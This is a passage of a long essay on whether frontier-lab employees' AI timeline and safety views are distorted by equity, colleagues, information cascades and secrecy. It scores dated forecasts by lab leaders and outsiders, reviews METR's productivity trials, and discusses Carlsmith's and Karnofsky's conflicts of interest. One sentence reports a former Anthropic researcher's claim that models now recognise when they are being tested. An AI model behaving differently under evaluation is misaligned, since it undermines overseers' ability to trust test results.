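Ben's denial makes the truth worse for Ana, which gives her more reason to avoid it, even though she doesn't copy him and he doesn't pressure her. Ben faces the same choice, so the same warning can lead them both to accept the truth or both to deny it.

The effect reverses if Ben's mistaken optimism benefits Ana. Suppose a flawed project has a small positive value, but not enough to justify the effort. If Ben works on it anyway, Ana gets part of the benefit, so the bad news is less painful and easier for her to accept. Beliefs also tend to pass from managers to staff, because a manager's mistakes hurt staff more than the reverse. If Ben were Ana's boss and she would lose 15 instead of 5 from his mistake, accepting the warning would cause her 7.5 of dread,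 and she would have a much stronger motive to share his denial. He would have less reason to adopt her beliefs.

A frontier lab meets some of these conditions. Its employees are affected by one another's decisions through the share price and any danger their models create. An engineer who rightly takes a warning seriously is no safer if her colleagues ignore it and train a dangerous system anyway, and she also has to live with the fear.

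Unlike Ana, she can protect herself from the company's failure by selling her shares or resigning. Denial about the business should therefore spread less once employees can sell freely. Neither step protects her from a catastrophe, so she would still have a motive to deny that risk after leaving, as do outsiders who can't influence the labs.

Inflated timelines are harder to derive from the model. Colleagues who expect rapid progress may work harder and raise the value of everyone's shares, in which case their optimism would make bad news easier for an employee to accept. If they persuade the company to build data centres it can't pay for, their optimism hurts her, and denial should spread.

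Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied shared denial at the level of a whole firm or market. He relied on cases such as NASA's two shuttle disasters, Enron and the mortgage bankers who bought houses near the top of the market. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that their coworkers regularly discuss AI improving itself, which fits poorly with a shared refusal to think about danger. Labs may be more prone to shared denial about whether their own safety plans are working.

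The example also shows why an organisation might silence someone whose warning it needs. Ana is 1.5 worse off if a critic convinces her but not Ben, while each of them gains 6 if the critic convinces both. Bénabou argues that organisations therefore benefit from protecting dissent in advance, even though everyone may want to ignore the dissenter once bad news arrives. At a lab, this favours channels that carry a warning to a whole team at once over a private word with one colleague.

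### Good and bad reasons to copy colleagues

Employees may also agree because they reasonably trust one another. In an information cascade, people state their views in turn, and after a few have spoken, the rest do better by following them than by relying on their own evidence.

Suppose a team is discussing whether a new training method will work, and success and failure seem equally likely at first. Each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The first two speakers both say that the method will work. The third has evidence that it won't. One of the earlier opinions cancels out her evidence, and the other leaves a 70% chance that the method will work, so she says that it will. The fourth person learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice. After a hundred people have spoken, the team's agreement still rests on the evidence of the first two. When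 the first two agree, they are wrong about 16% of the time, whereas the majority would almost never be wrong if all hundred people reported their own evidence.

Nobody in this meeting is biased unless someone treats the matching opinions as separate findings.

An employee may also agree out of conformity, because dissent would make her unpopular, even though she thinks her evidence is better than that of the people who spoke before her. An anonymous vote would reveal her doubts, but it wouldn't help in a cascade, where she sincerely believes what she said. The remedy for a cascade is to ask everyone for a forecast before the discussion starts. Strong new evidence, such as a clear failure of the method, should also end a cascade quickly, whereas conformity can persist despite it.

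Views on timelines are prone to cascades because few people have time to build a forecast from scratch, so much of the field can end up relying on the same source. The lab researcher who forecast spring 2027 for week-long tasks was extrapolating from METR's measurements. If an employee, an academic and a policy adviser all did the same, their agreement would be little more evidence than one forecast. They would also all be wrong if progress on METR's tasks were a poor guide to progress on real research. Deferring to METR may still be wiser than guessing, as long as people say they are deferring.

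One way to judge how much a colleague's forecast adds is to ask her what it would have been if she hadn't known the forecasts of the three people she trusts most. If she can't answer, her forecast may still be good, but it shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Outsiders who work with the labs

Some of the people best placed to check lab employees' views depend on lab employees for information. Buck Shlegeris, for instance, talks to lab researchers all the time. Others, such as Tom Cunningham, used to work at a lab. Critics may worry that such people become too friendly with the companies they are supposed to judge.

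In the Google study, the relationships that predicted matching bets were mostly professional. Employees who turned to each other for ideas or advice tended to bet alike, but friendship did not make people's bets more similar. In the experiments on the sale of a company, agents also favoured their clients whether or not the two had chatted beforehand. An outside evaluator may therefore absorb a lab's assumptions just by relying on its staff to explain what a test result means, even if she doesn't socialise with them.

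The Google results suggest that evaluators who work inside a lab would be more exposed to colleagues' influence than those who call once a week. But they would also hear about problems that are left out of reports. Keeping evaluators at a distance could protect their independence but leave them with very little to evaluate.

An outsider may think better of a lab after working with it because she found its staff careful, or she may have agreed to the work because she already thought well of the lab. To distinguish these explanations from undue influence, an evaluator could write down before a project begins what evidence would lead her to criticise the company publicly. If she later found that evidence but softened her judgment anyway, critics could ask her to explain that specific change rather than only accuse her of being friendly with the lab.

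Colleagues may also influence outsiders who refuse to deal with the labs. An evaluator may lose access to a company she works with if she criticises it, but if she praises it, she may lose the trust of people who want it to stop. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on who pays her and where she hopes to work next.

### Secrecy and talks by company leaders

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can correct a mistaken belief. Google's internal prediction markets covered more than 60% of its main quarterly goals, but the company left out some projects because they were too sensitive for so many employees to see. It also ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, so employees couldn't use the markets to pool what they knew about those goals.

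An employee at a lab who doubts a secret result can discuss it only with others who are allowed to know about it. If they all sit near one another and work for the same manager, she may hear the same interpretation from all of them. This can happen without the contempt for uncleared outsiders that Ellsberg described, because she might value an outsider's opinion highly and still be unable to ask for it.

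Company leaders can also limit what colleagues learn from one another. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had prediction markets closed or restricted after the markets forecast trouble with a project. One of the projects later became a well-known failure. The managers may have had legitimate reasons, since a forecast of failure can be inside information that affects how employees may trade their shares. Either way, employees could no longer use the markets to see whether many colleagues shared their doubts.

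New employees may hear more from their leaders than from anyone outside their team. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes new recruits attending their first company-wide meeting, where the founders joked with each other about new technology. In Bénabou's model, staff in such a setting have reason to adopt their leaders' beliefs because the leaders' mistakes affect them so much. A simpler possibility, raised in the study of Google's markets, is that newcomers mistake an ambitious target for a forecast. A lab's chief executive could create the same confusion by announcing a date for automating research, even without intending to persuade anyone.

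Leaders can also make it easier to disagree with them. At a company-wide meeting, a senior Google executive admitted that the company had failed for six quarters to meet its stated goal of hiring someone to lead an important project, and that employees had bet heavily against the hire. The executive joked about being shocked by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then explained how the plans had changed. Google made the hire that quarter. The employees' bets seem to have helped the leaders see that the original plan wasn't working.

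## Whose forecasts have been more accurate

The most direct way to check whether lab employees' timelines are biased is to compare their past forecasts with what happened. If employees expect fast progress because of their shares or colleagues, most of their forecasts should be too early. Ordinary lab employees have left few dated forecasts, so most of the record comes from chief executives, companies and outsiders.

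### How to score a forecast

One way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. If an engineer expects a model to pass an exam in 12 months and it takes 18, her score is ln(12/18), or about −0.41. A negative score means she expected the event too early, and a positive score means too late. If one event takes twice as long as predicted and another takes half as long, the scores are −0.69 and +0.69, which cancel out in an average.

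A chip shortage could make every forecaster's predictions look too early, so a negative average for lab employees is a sign of bias only if outsiders who answered the same questions at the same time had a higher average.

Leaving out forecasts that can't be scored yet distorts the average. Suppose an engineer predicts that each of four events will take 12 months, and they take 6, 9, 18 and 36. Her average score is −0.13, which means her forecasts were slightly too early. But someone who checks after a year can score only the two events that have happened, and their average is +0.49, so her forecasts will look much too late. Similarly, a forecast for 2040 can be scored today only if the event has already happened, in which case it will look far too late. Any tally made now will therefore tend to make people's AI forecasts look too late, especially if they have long timelines.

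We can put an upper limit on an overdue forecast's score even before the event happens. If the engineer's model has not passed the exam after 15 months, her score will be below ln(12/15), or −0.22, whenever it passes.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Dario Amodei said on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The word "may" makes the second claim impossible to score. He did not say whose code he meant.

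Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the first claim a little over seven months later, charitably counting only Anthropic's own code. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged (added to a shared codebase), and about 90% on a minority of teams. It took Amodei's middle estimate to be 4.5 months and expected the real wait to be 9 to 15 months, which gives a score between −0.69 and −1.20. Even if we use six months, the end of Amodei's range, the best score for a wait of 9 to 15 months is −0.41.

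Fortune (2026) judged the forecast more favorably, writing in January 2026 that it had turned out largely true at Anthropic. Its evidence was the company's statement that Claude had written almost all of one product, which is weak evidence about the whole company. If Anthropic did reach the milestone that month, it took ten months and the score is −0.80. The score would be lower still if Amodei meant code in general, because AI was writing 20% to 40% of code at most other businesses. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, but that could be true without any of them having reached 90%.

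Amodei also graded himself generously. In September 2025 he put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at "70, 80, 90%". He later said his forecast was "absolutely true" within the company. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all of its code, he said it was true of many teams. Redwood Research points out that he had an incentive to imply both that his forecast had come true and that progress was fast. An Anthropic employee also made the 90% claim at a conference, and Redwood's author thinks it was false. If he is right, the employee was wrong about a current fact at their own company, where inside information should have helped most.

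Redwood's author relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't fully check his estimate. He had also doubted the forecast from the start. He guesses that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. But he didn't publish a probability beforehand, so this comparison depends on his memory.

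### "Powerful AI" and the research intern

Anthropic's best-known forecast exists in several versions. In a submission to the American government on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page summarising the submission, Anthropic made the much stronger claim that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Four days after the submission, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take two, three or maybe four years, and that he was 70% or 80% confident.

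Anthropic defines powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on a task for days or weeks, and can use a computer and control laboratory equipment. Nobody can score the forecast yet because its window runs into 2027. But in June 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two, which suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

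If Amodei's newer dates are right, the score will depend mostly on which version of the old forecast we use. The web page's date, January 2027, was 22 months away in March 2025. The actual wait would be 27 to 39 months, which gives a score between −0.20 and −0.57. If we instead use three years, the middle of the range he gave at the Council on Foreign Relations, the score is between +0.29 and −0.08. Critics and defenders could therefore each choose the version that suits their case without misquoting anyone.

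Forecasts by ordinary employees are harder to find. Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher, recently said he personally expects "broadly superhuman" AI around the end of 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. It is also too soon to score this forecast.

OpenAI's research-intern forecast looks much better. In October 2025, Sam Altman predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September 2026, that it had met the goal by its own measurements. That gives the forecast a score of about zero, the best of any lab forecast here.

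But OpenAI set and defined the goal, measured the result and announced it, and it was looking for new investors that month. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are shorter than the longest tasks in the definition. A stricter judge might have said that a system needing this much help was not yet an intern, and that OpenAI was therefore late.

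A goal also differs from a forecast because the company can work towards it. If OpenAI had fallen behind in the spring, it could have moved more researchers onto the project. Hitting the date is good evidence that its leaders can plan a year ahead, and weaker evidence that they can predict the whole field. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a harder test.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has admitted an error in the same direction as Amodei's. He told staff on 2 July 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had not progressed as quickly as he expected, according to Paul and Rozen in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected* quotes him as saying that their development over at least four months "hasn't really accelerated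 in the way that we expected". He gave no date, so we cannot score his forecast. Reuters had the remark from a recording of an internal meeting, which makes it better evidence of what he believed than a speech to investors would be. But he was also explaining the shortcomings of a reorganisation, which gave him a reason to blame slow technology rather than his own plan.

### First-hand impressions of speed

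Lab employees often support short timelines by describing how much faster they now work. In a 2025 trial, METR tested whether people can judge their own speedup. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they already knew well, and randomly decided whether AI could be used on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley 2026) notes that the developers nevertheless believed AI was speeding them up.

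They had as much first-hand experience of their own work as anyone could have, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. A lab engineer who says that Claude doubles her speed is making the same kind of guess.

The trial used tools from early 2025, and the result may no longer hold. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data unreliable, so Bowley objects to posts that present the 18% as a new finding.

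Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away others. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and two with AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helps most. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 and that its figures understate the gain.

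Developers who turn down paid work to keep using AI clearly believe that it helps them. Like the mortgage managers who bought houses in 2005, they acted on their belief with their own money at stake. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong.

People may still be able to tell where AI helps them more than elsewhere, even if they misjudge by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had predicted AI would make much shorter, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

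In a separate survey published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests that its staff remembered its earlier finding that people overestimate their gains. They may have corrected for that error, or they may have given modest answers because they had learned that their colleagues respect them more.

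Labs also measure how much AI is speeding up their own research. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, although they also had more computing power. One team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. These figures show how heavily researchers rely on agents, but not how much faster research is going, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures.

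Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Redwood's author had earlier warned that AI lets people easily produce large amounts of low-value code. If that happened at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would overstate the gain.

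If lab employees overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, as METR's first group did, their timelines may be too short even if they are honest and indifferent to money. Someone who thinks AI has already doubled the pace of research will expect the next advance sooner than someone who thinks it has raised the pace by a tenth. Outsiders who use the same tools could make the same mistake, but lab employees use them more and may trust their experience more.

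### What outsiders predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute judged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked the panel to predict the best score any AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

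If that took three months instead of the five years they expected, the score is ln(60/3), or about +3.0. This error is far larger than any of Amodei's, but a reader suggested in a comment on the institute's post that it looks worse than it was. The test had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so much of the apparent five-year error comes from two extra problems. The institute adds that the error was not a fluke, because experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on three other tests.

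The panel also doesn't represent outsiders well, because it includes people from AI companies. If they made the same error, working in the industry didn't keep them from underestimating progress.

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, has no unresolved forecasts because every question asked about values at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. The 421 participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

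| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
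| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These participants held timelines as short as those of many lab employees, and their forecasts of AI's abilities were roughly right or slightly too cautious. Their revenue forecast was much too low. The three companies began 2025 with about $6.4 billion in revenue, so if revenue grew steadily, it passed $16 billion after about seven months. Participants had expected twelve, which gives a score of +0.54. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. People with short timelines therefore don't seem to have been too optimistic about the near future, although a year of accurate forecasts about tests doesn't show who is right about 2030.

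*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the pace described in its own scenario. At that pace, something expected in 12 months would take about 18, so the scenario's score is roughly −0.43. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion by June, about two months after the scenario was published, but that took until October. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, and AI Futures Project judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

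They graded their own work, and the result depends on the averaging method. They preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the median pace is 84%, which gives a score of −0.17. They also published more unwelcome conclusions than Amodei did. They reported that their timelines had lengthened during 2025, and the AI Futures Project wrote in a reply to a reader that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, before METR's trial appeared.

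Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI by then and had given up, or expected to give up, most of his financial interest in its success. The scenario's dates matched his median forecast when the team began writing, according to his co-author Eli Lifland in AXRP's *50* (2026). If his time at OpenAI still made him expect AI too early, the cause was more likely something he had absorbed there than his financial interest.

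Two of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts placed events later than they happened. In his 2021 story of the years to 2026, written before he joined OpenAI, he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025. Both came in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so he scores about +0.8 and +1.1. These errors are weak evidence that OpenAI made his forecasts less cautious. A co-author of *AI 2027* chose the examples to show how well he had done, and export limits are a political decision. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda that did not appear, which was an error in the opposite direction.

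Many people who don't own shares in a frontier lab have also made forecasts that were far too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes programmer Victor Taelin's offer to bet up to $100,000 that HOC, which is not a frontier lab, would have AGI by the end of 2025. The collection marks this as false. It rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false.

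### Do typical employees expect too little?

Leo Gao's claim that the typical lab employee underpredicts AI capabilities is plausible, and he is well placed to make it. But nobody seems to have published the data that would test it, which would be dated forecasts from a broad sample of a lab's staff. Stephanie Chan's remark that the speed of progress still surprises her every few months fits his claim, as does the cautious median forecast of a panel that includes some lab staff. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg are counterexamples, but they are chief executives, and Gao was describing ordinary employees.

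The overall record doesn't show that lab employees forecast worse than outsiders. Lab leaders have mostly been too early and expert panels mostly too late, but they were usually answering different questions. Panels predicted test scores, which rose quickly, while Amodei and Zuckerberg predicted how useful AI would be in practice, which has often lagged. Epoch AI quotes a similar observation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect and useful as slowly as people with long timelines expect. The difference in errors may therefore be due more to the questions than to the forecasters' employers. Revenue, however, has grown faster than even enthusiasts predicted.

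The record of leaders' forecasts also depends on which ones journalists repeat, and they have little reason to repeat dull ones. If Amodei had made ten forecasts that spring and nine had been modest and correct, most people would still remember the tenth. The evidence against leaders' forecasts is good enough to justify moving their dates later when they predict how widely people will use AI, but too thin to justify the same correction for their employees.

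The Forecasting Research Institute could soon publish the average error of each group on its panel as the questions resolve. This would be better evidence than anyone has now, though the panel includes so few frontier lab staff that the comparison would detect only a large difference in accuracy.

### Why strategy has no score

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the four years since he left OpenAI had been "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But in a real experiment, the two groups must not affect each other. He also said that within months of Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, a promise of stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, other companies had followed. Comparing the two companies would miss any good Anthropic did by making OpenAI more careful, and any harm it did by competing with OpenAI and making it hurry.

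The same fact can also support either side. Amodei said that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race, and that ChatGPT came out in the meantime. He counts the delay as proof of restraint. A critic could answer that the race began anyway and that Anthropic then joined it. Unlike a forecast with a deadline, this disagreement won't be settled by a particular date.

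Some of the beliefs that support a strategy can be scored as forecasts. Redwood's author says that many Anthropic employees believed the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that its leaders left this convenient misconception uncorrected. An employee who had recorded that belief as a forecast could have checked it by March 2025, when Anthropic told the American government that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, by many measures, the most capable AI system on sale. The employee would have learned that the forecast was wrong, but not whether the company's actions had made the world safer or more dangerous.

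## How much to discount an employee's opinion, and what reduces the need

A listener who suspects that a lab distorts its employees' opinions still has to decide how much weight to give them. The listener can calculate this with likelihood ratios, but nobody has measured the inputs, so the numbers used here are assumptions.

### A worked example

Maya, an imaginary civil servant, thinks there is a 30% chance of fast progress, meaning that AI will do most AI research within five years. She asks an expert with no ties to a lab whether fast progress is coming. Such experts say "yes" 80% of the time if it is and 30% of the time if it isn't. A "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, which changes Maya's odds of 3 to 7 into 8 to 7 and raises her estimate to 53%.

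Suppose Maya asks a lab employee instead, and that working at the lab turns half of would-be "no" answers into "yes". If fast progress is coming, 90% of employees say "yes". If it isn't, 65% do. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.65, or 1.38, and a "yes" raises her estimate to only 37%.

An employee's "no" is as strong evidence as an outsider's. Employees are half as likely to say "no" whether fast progress is coming (10% instead of 20%) or not (35% instead of 70%), so the ratio between the two chances is the same as for outsiders. A "no" from either lowers Maya's estimate to 11%.

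Maya also needs to discount an employee's opinion if the lab changes nobody's mind but half of the people who would say "no" never join. Of every 100 possible recruits, 80 believers and 10 doubters would then join if fast progress is coming, and 30 believers and 35 doubters would join if it isn't. A "yes" from a randomly chosen employee would have a likelihood ratio of 1.93, which raises Maya's probability of fast progress to 45%.

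| What the lab does | Maya's estimate after a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 11% |
| Half of would-be doubters never join | 45% | 8% |
| Half of would-be "no" answers become "yes" | 37% | 11% |
| Every would-be "no" becomes "yes" | 30% | nobody says "no" |

She can use these figures even if she is unsure whether labs bias their staff. If she thinks the lab is equally likely to have no effect or to turn half of the "no" answers into "yes", her estimate should be 43% after she hears a "yes".

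Counting the same evidence several times can mislead her more than bias does. If ten employees at the lab that halves the "no" answers had each studied the question independently and all said "yes", her estimate should rise to 92%. If one of the ten had said "no", it should rise only to 70%. But if all ten are repeating a forecast from one internal talk, the last nine would have said "yes" whatever the truth, and her estimate should stay at 37%. Asking each of them where the forecast came from would help her more than asking about their shares.

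The example assumes the lab pushes people towards "yes". But Leo Gao thinks lab employees tend to expect too little progress. If the lab turned "yes" answers into "no", Maya should trust a "yes" and discount a "no". She therefore can't be sure which way to adjust an employee's view on timelines. She can be surer when she asks whether the employee's own company makes the world safer, because pay and colleagues both encourage a "yes".

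### Which statements to trust most

Someone who speaks against their own interest resembles the employee who says "no". An Anthropic engineer who calls her employer reckless risks her shares and her friendships at work, so her opinion deserves nearly its full weight. A former employee who has already collected the money has less to lose, so their criticism deserves less weight. Axios noted that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his stock had vested, whereas other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

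A listener who can check a speaker's claim doesn't need to assess his motives. Coxon told Axios that models now know when somebody is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. Researchers outside the labs can look for this in released models. His claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade is harder to check, because it is about what hundreds of his former colleagues think.

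An employee who can't reveal her evidence can still say what outsiders should expect to see. For example, she might say, "If I'm right, by next June a public model will finish this kind of project without help." Outsiders can check that prediction in June, but they have no way to check "You would agree if you had seen what I have."

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

A person can also take precautions before joining a lab. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and came to lead a team investigating how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. On 3 November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave.

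He worried that working at Anthropic would distort his views, because the company might be an echo chamber and people readily absorb opinions from those around them. He felt lucky to have formed and published many of his main views on AI before he joined, and he planned to stay in touch with people who had varied perspectives. But he would not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance.

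Published views are the best of these protections because they let other people measure a change. Carlsmith put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's whole future at more than 10%. He wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He believed he was substantially more worried about AI with the wrong aims than the typical person at Anthropic. If he gives a figure of 2% in 2028, readers will know that his estimate has fallen. They won't know whether evidence or the people around him changed his mind, but they can ask him which of his earlier arguments failed.

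Carlsmith negotiated his terms for public writing before he started. Anthropic must approve anything specifically about his work there. He can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated about his plans. He expected some friction from informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the writing he wanted. These terms are generous for a lab employee, but the approval rule applies to the design of Claude's values, the subject on which he will learn the most that outsiders don't know.

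His opinion of Anthropic was mixed before he joined. He thought it was probably good for the world, mainly because it was unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading company can do, such as study frightening behaviour in its models and share the results. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and he was wary of any hope that relied on Anthropic doing such things even if they would cripple its business. He wrote that the company might at some point have to decide whether to drop out of the race, that dropping out might be the right choice, and that he wished he were more confident it would do so. He had also heard that its staff were prone to groupthink and overestimated how far the company would put safety above profit. He couldn't judge this from outside and planned to see for himself.

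One reader thought Carlsmith's post fully justified not working at Anthropic, and that he was straining to justify taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith probably just weighed the objections and answers differently. The first reader also argued that Carlsmith could have worked for an international treaty to restrain every lab, a point that doesn't depend on his motives.

### The dispute over his equity

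Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his life so he could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic, or to see its shares and the AI shares he already owned lose value. In the comments, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity at all. The reader argued that anyone who evaluates an AI's character should make sure they won't lose a huge sum if they find that further training or release would be unsafe.

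Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Employees who influence a decision such as whether to drop out of the race could lose a lot of money by choosing safety. Their shares might bias their judgment, or they might see what was best for the world and still prefer something else. He thought refusing the shares would solve much of this, although people can also fear for their salaries.

But he would not casually turn down that much money. He could donate it, and it would give him security, freedom in his later career, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He said he cared about these things for his own sake as well as for the good he could do. He decided to accept the equity for now, talk to colleagues and friends, and give it up later if he decided he should.

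The weakness of this plan is that he will reconsider when he already has the shares and the colleagues. By then he may see the shares as something he could lose, and in the experiments, thinking in terms of losses made people more prone to wishful thinking. Refusing equity is therefore probably easiest before the job starts.

Carlsmith was also unsure what rule labs should follow. They could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash and match everyone else's total pay. Either would remove the conflict without making safety work less attractive. If only safety staff gave up their equity and got nothing in return, they would take a very large pay cut, and researchers who care about both safety and money might work on capabilities instead.

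An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that his equity hardly affected his decisions. He couldn't recall ever thinking about his shares when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, as experiments on the bias blind spot also suggest. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

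His argument about donations was better. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity, but many colleagues with similar values were giving too, so he would have almost as much reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned no shares. If his colleagues plan to give $50 billion to causes he supports and his own gift would add $10 million, refusing his shares would reduce the total by 0.02%. Giving up his equity therefore wouldn't make him impartial, but that doesn't mean he is impartial now. He pointed out that most people reading his comment were in a similar position. An AI safety organisation that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff also has a financial interest in Anthropic's share price, even if none of its own staff own shares.

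The employee thought that his social and professional surroundings distorted his views far more than his equity did, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily matter ten times as much. The experiments on agents in a company sale fit his view, since agents favoured their clients even on a fixed fee. But if both influences are real, a large social bias doesn't justify accepting a financial one too. Another participant drew that conclusion and wanted lab staff to refuse equity and to have an explicit plan for handling the influence of the people they spend time with.

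Refusing equity also affects how other people hear a warning. Many outsiders dismiss talk of extinction because they think it is good for business, so someone who speaks to the public is more credible without shares. Inside the company, holding shares may make an employee more credible. One commenter imagined an employee telling colleagues that a safety measure would hurt her equity as much as theirs, and asking them to support it anyway. Some participants cared more about Carlsmith's equity than about an ordinary employee's, because he might have to vouch publicly for Claude's safety.

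Selling company shares removes only part of an employee's conflict of interest. An engineer who sells her Anthropic shares and buys shares in a chipmaker still gains if AI companies keep expanding, though she no longer has a financial reason to think well of Anthropic in particular.

Anthropic has tried to address financial motives when hiring. Axios reported in August 2026 that all candidates have a culture interview, and that one candidate was asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another candidate wrote anonymously that he had admitted he would not be happy, and that he thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Once candidates know the question, it may mostly select people who can give the right answer. Even a sincere answer can't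 show how someone will feel after owning $20 million in shares for two years.

### Karnofsky and the limits of disclosure

Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, can't remove his conflict of interest by refusing shares, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In 2024 he moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to study which AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe and how to detect them early. He said he moved because he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his role in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, especially given his marriage.

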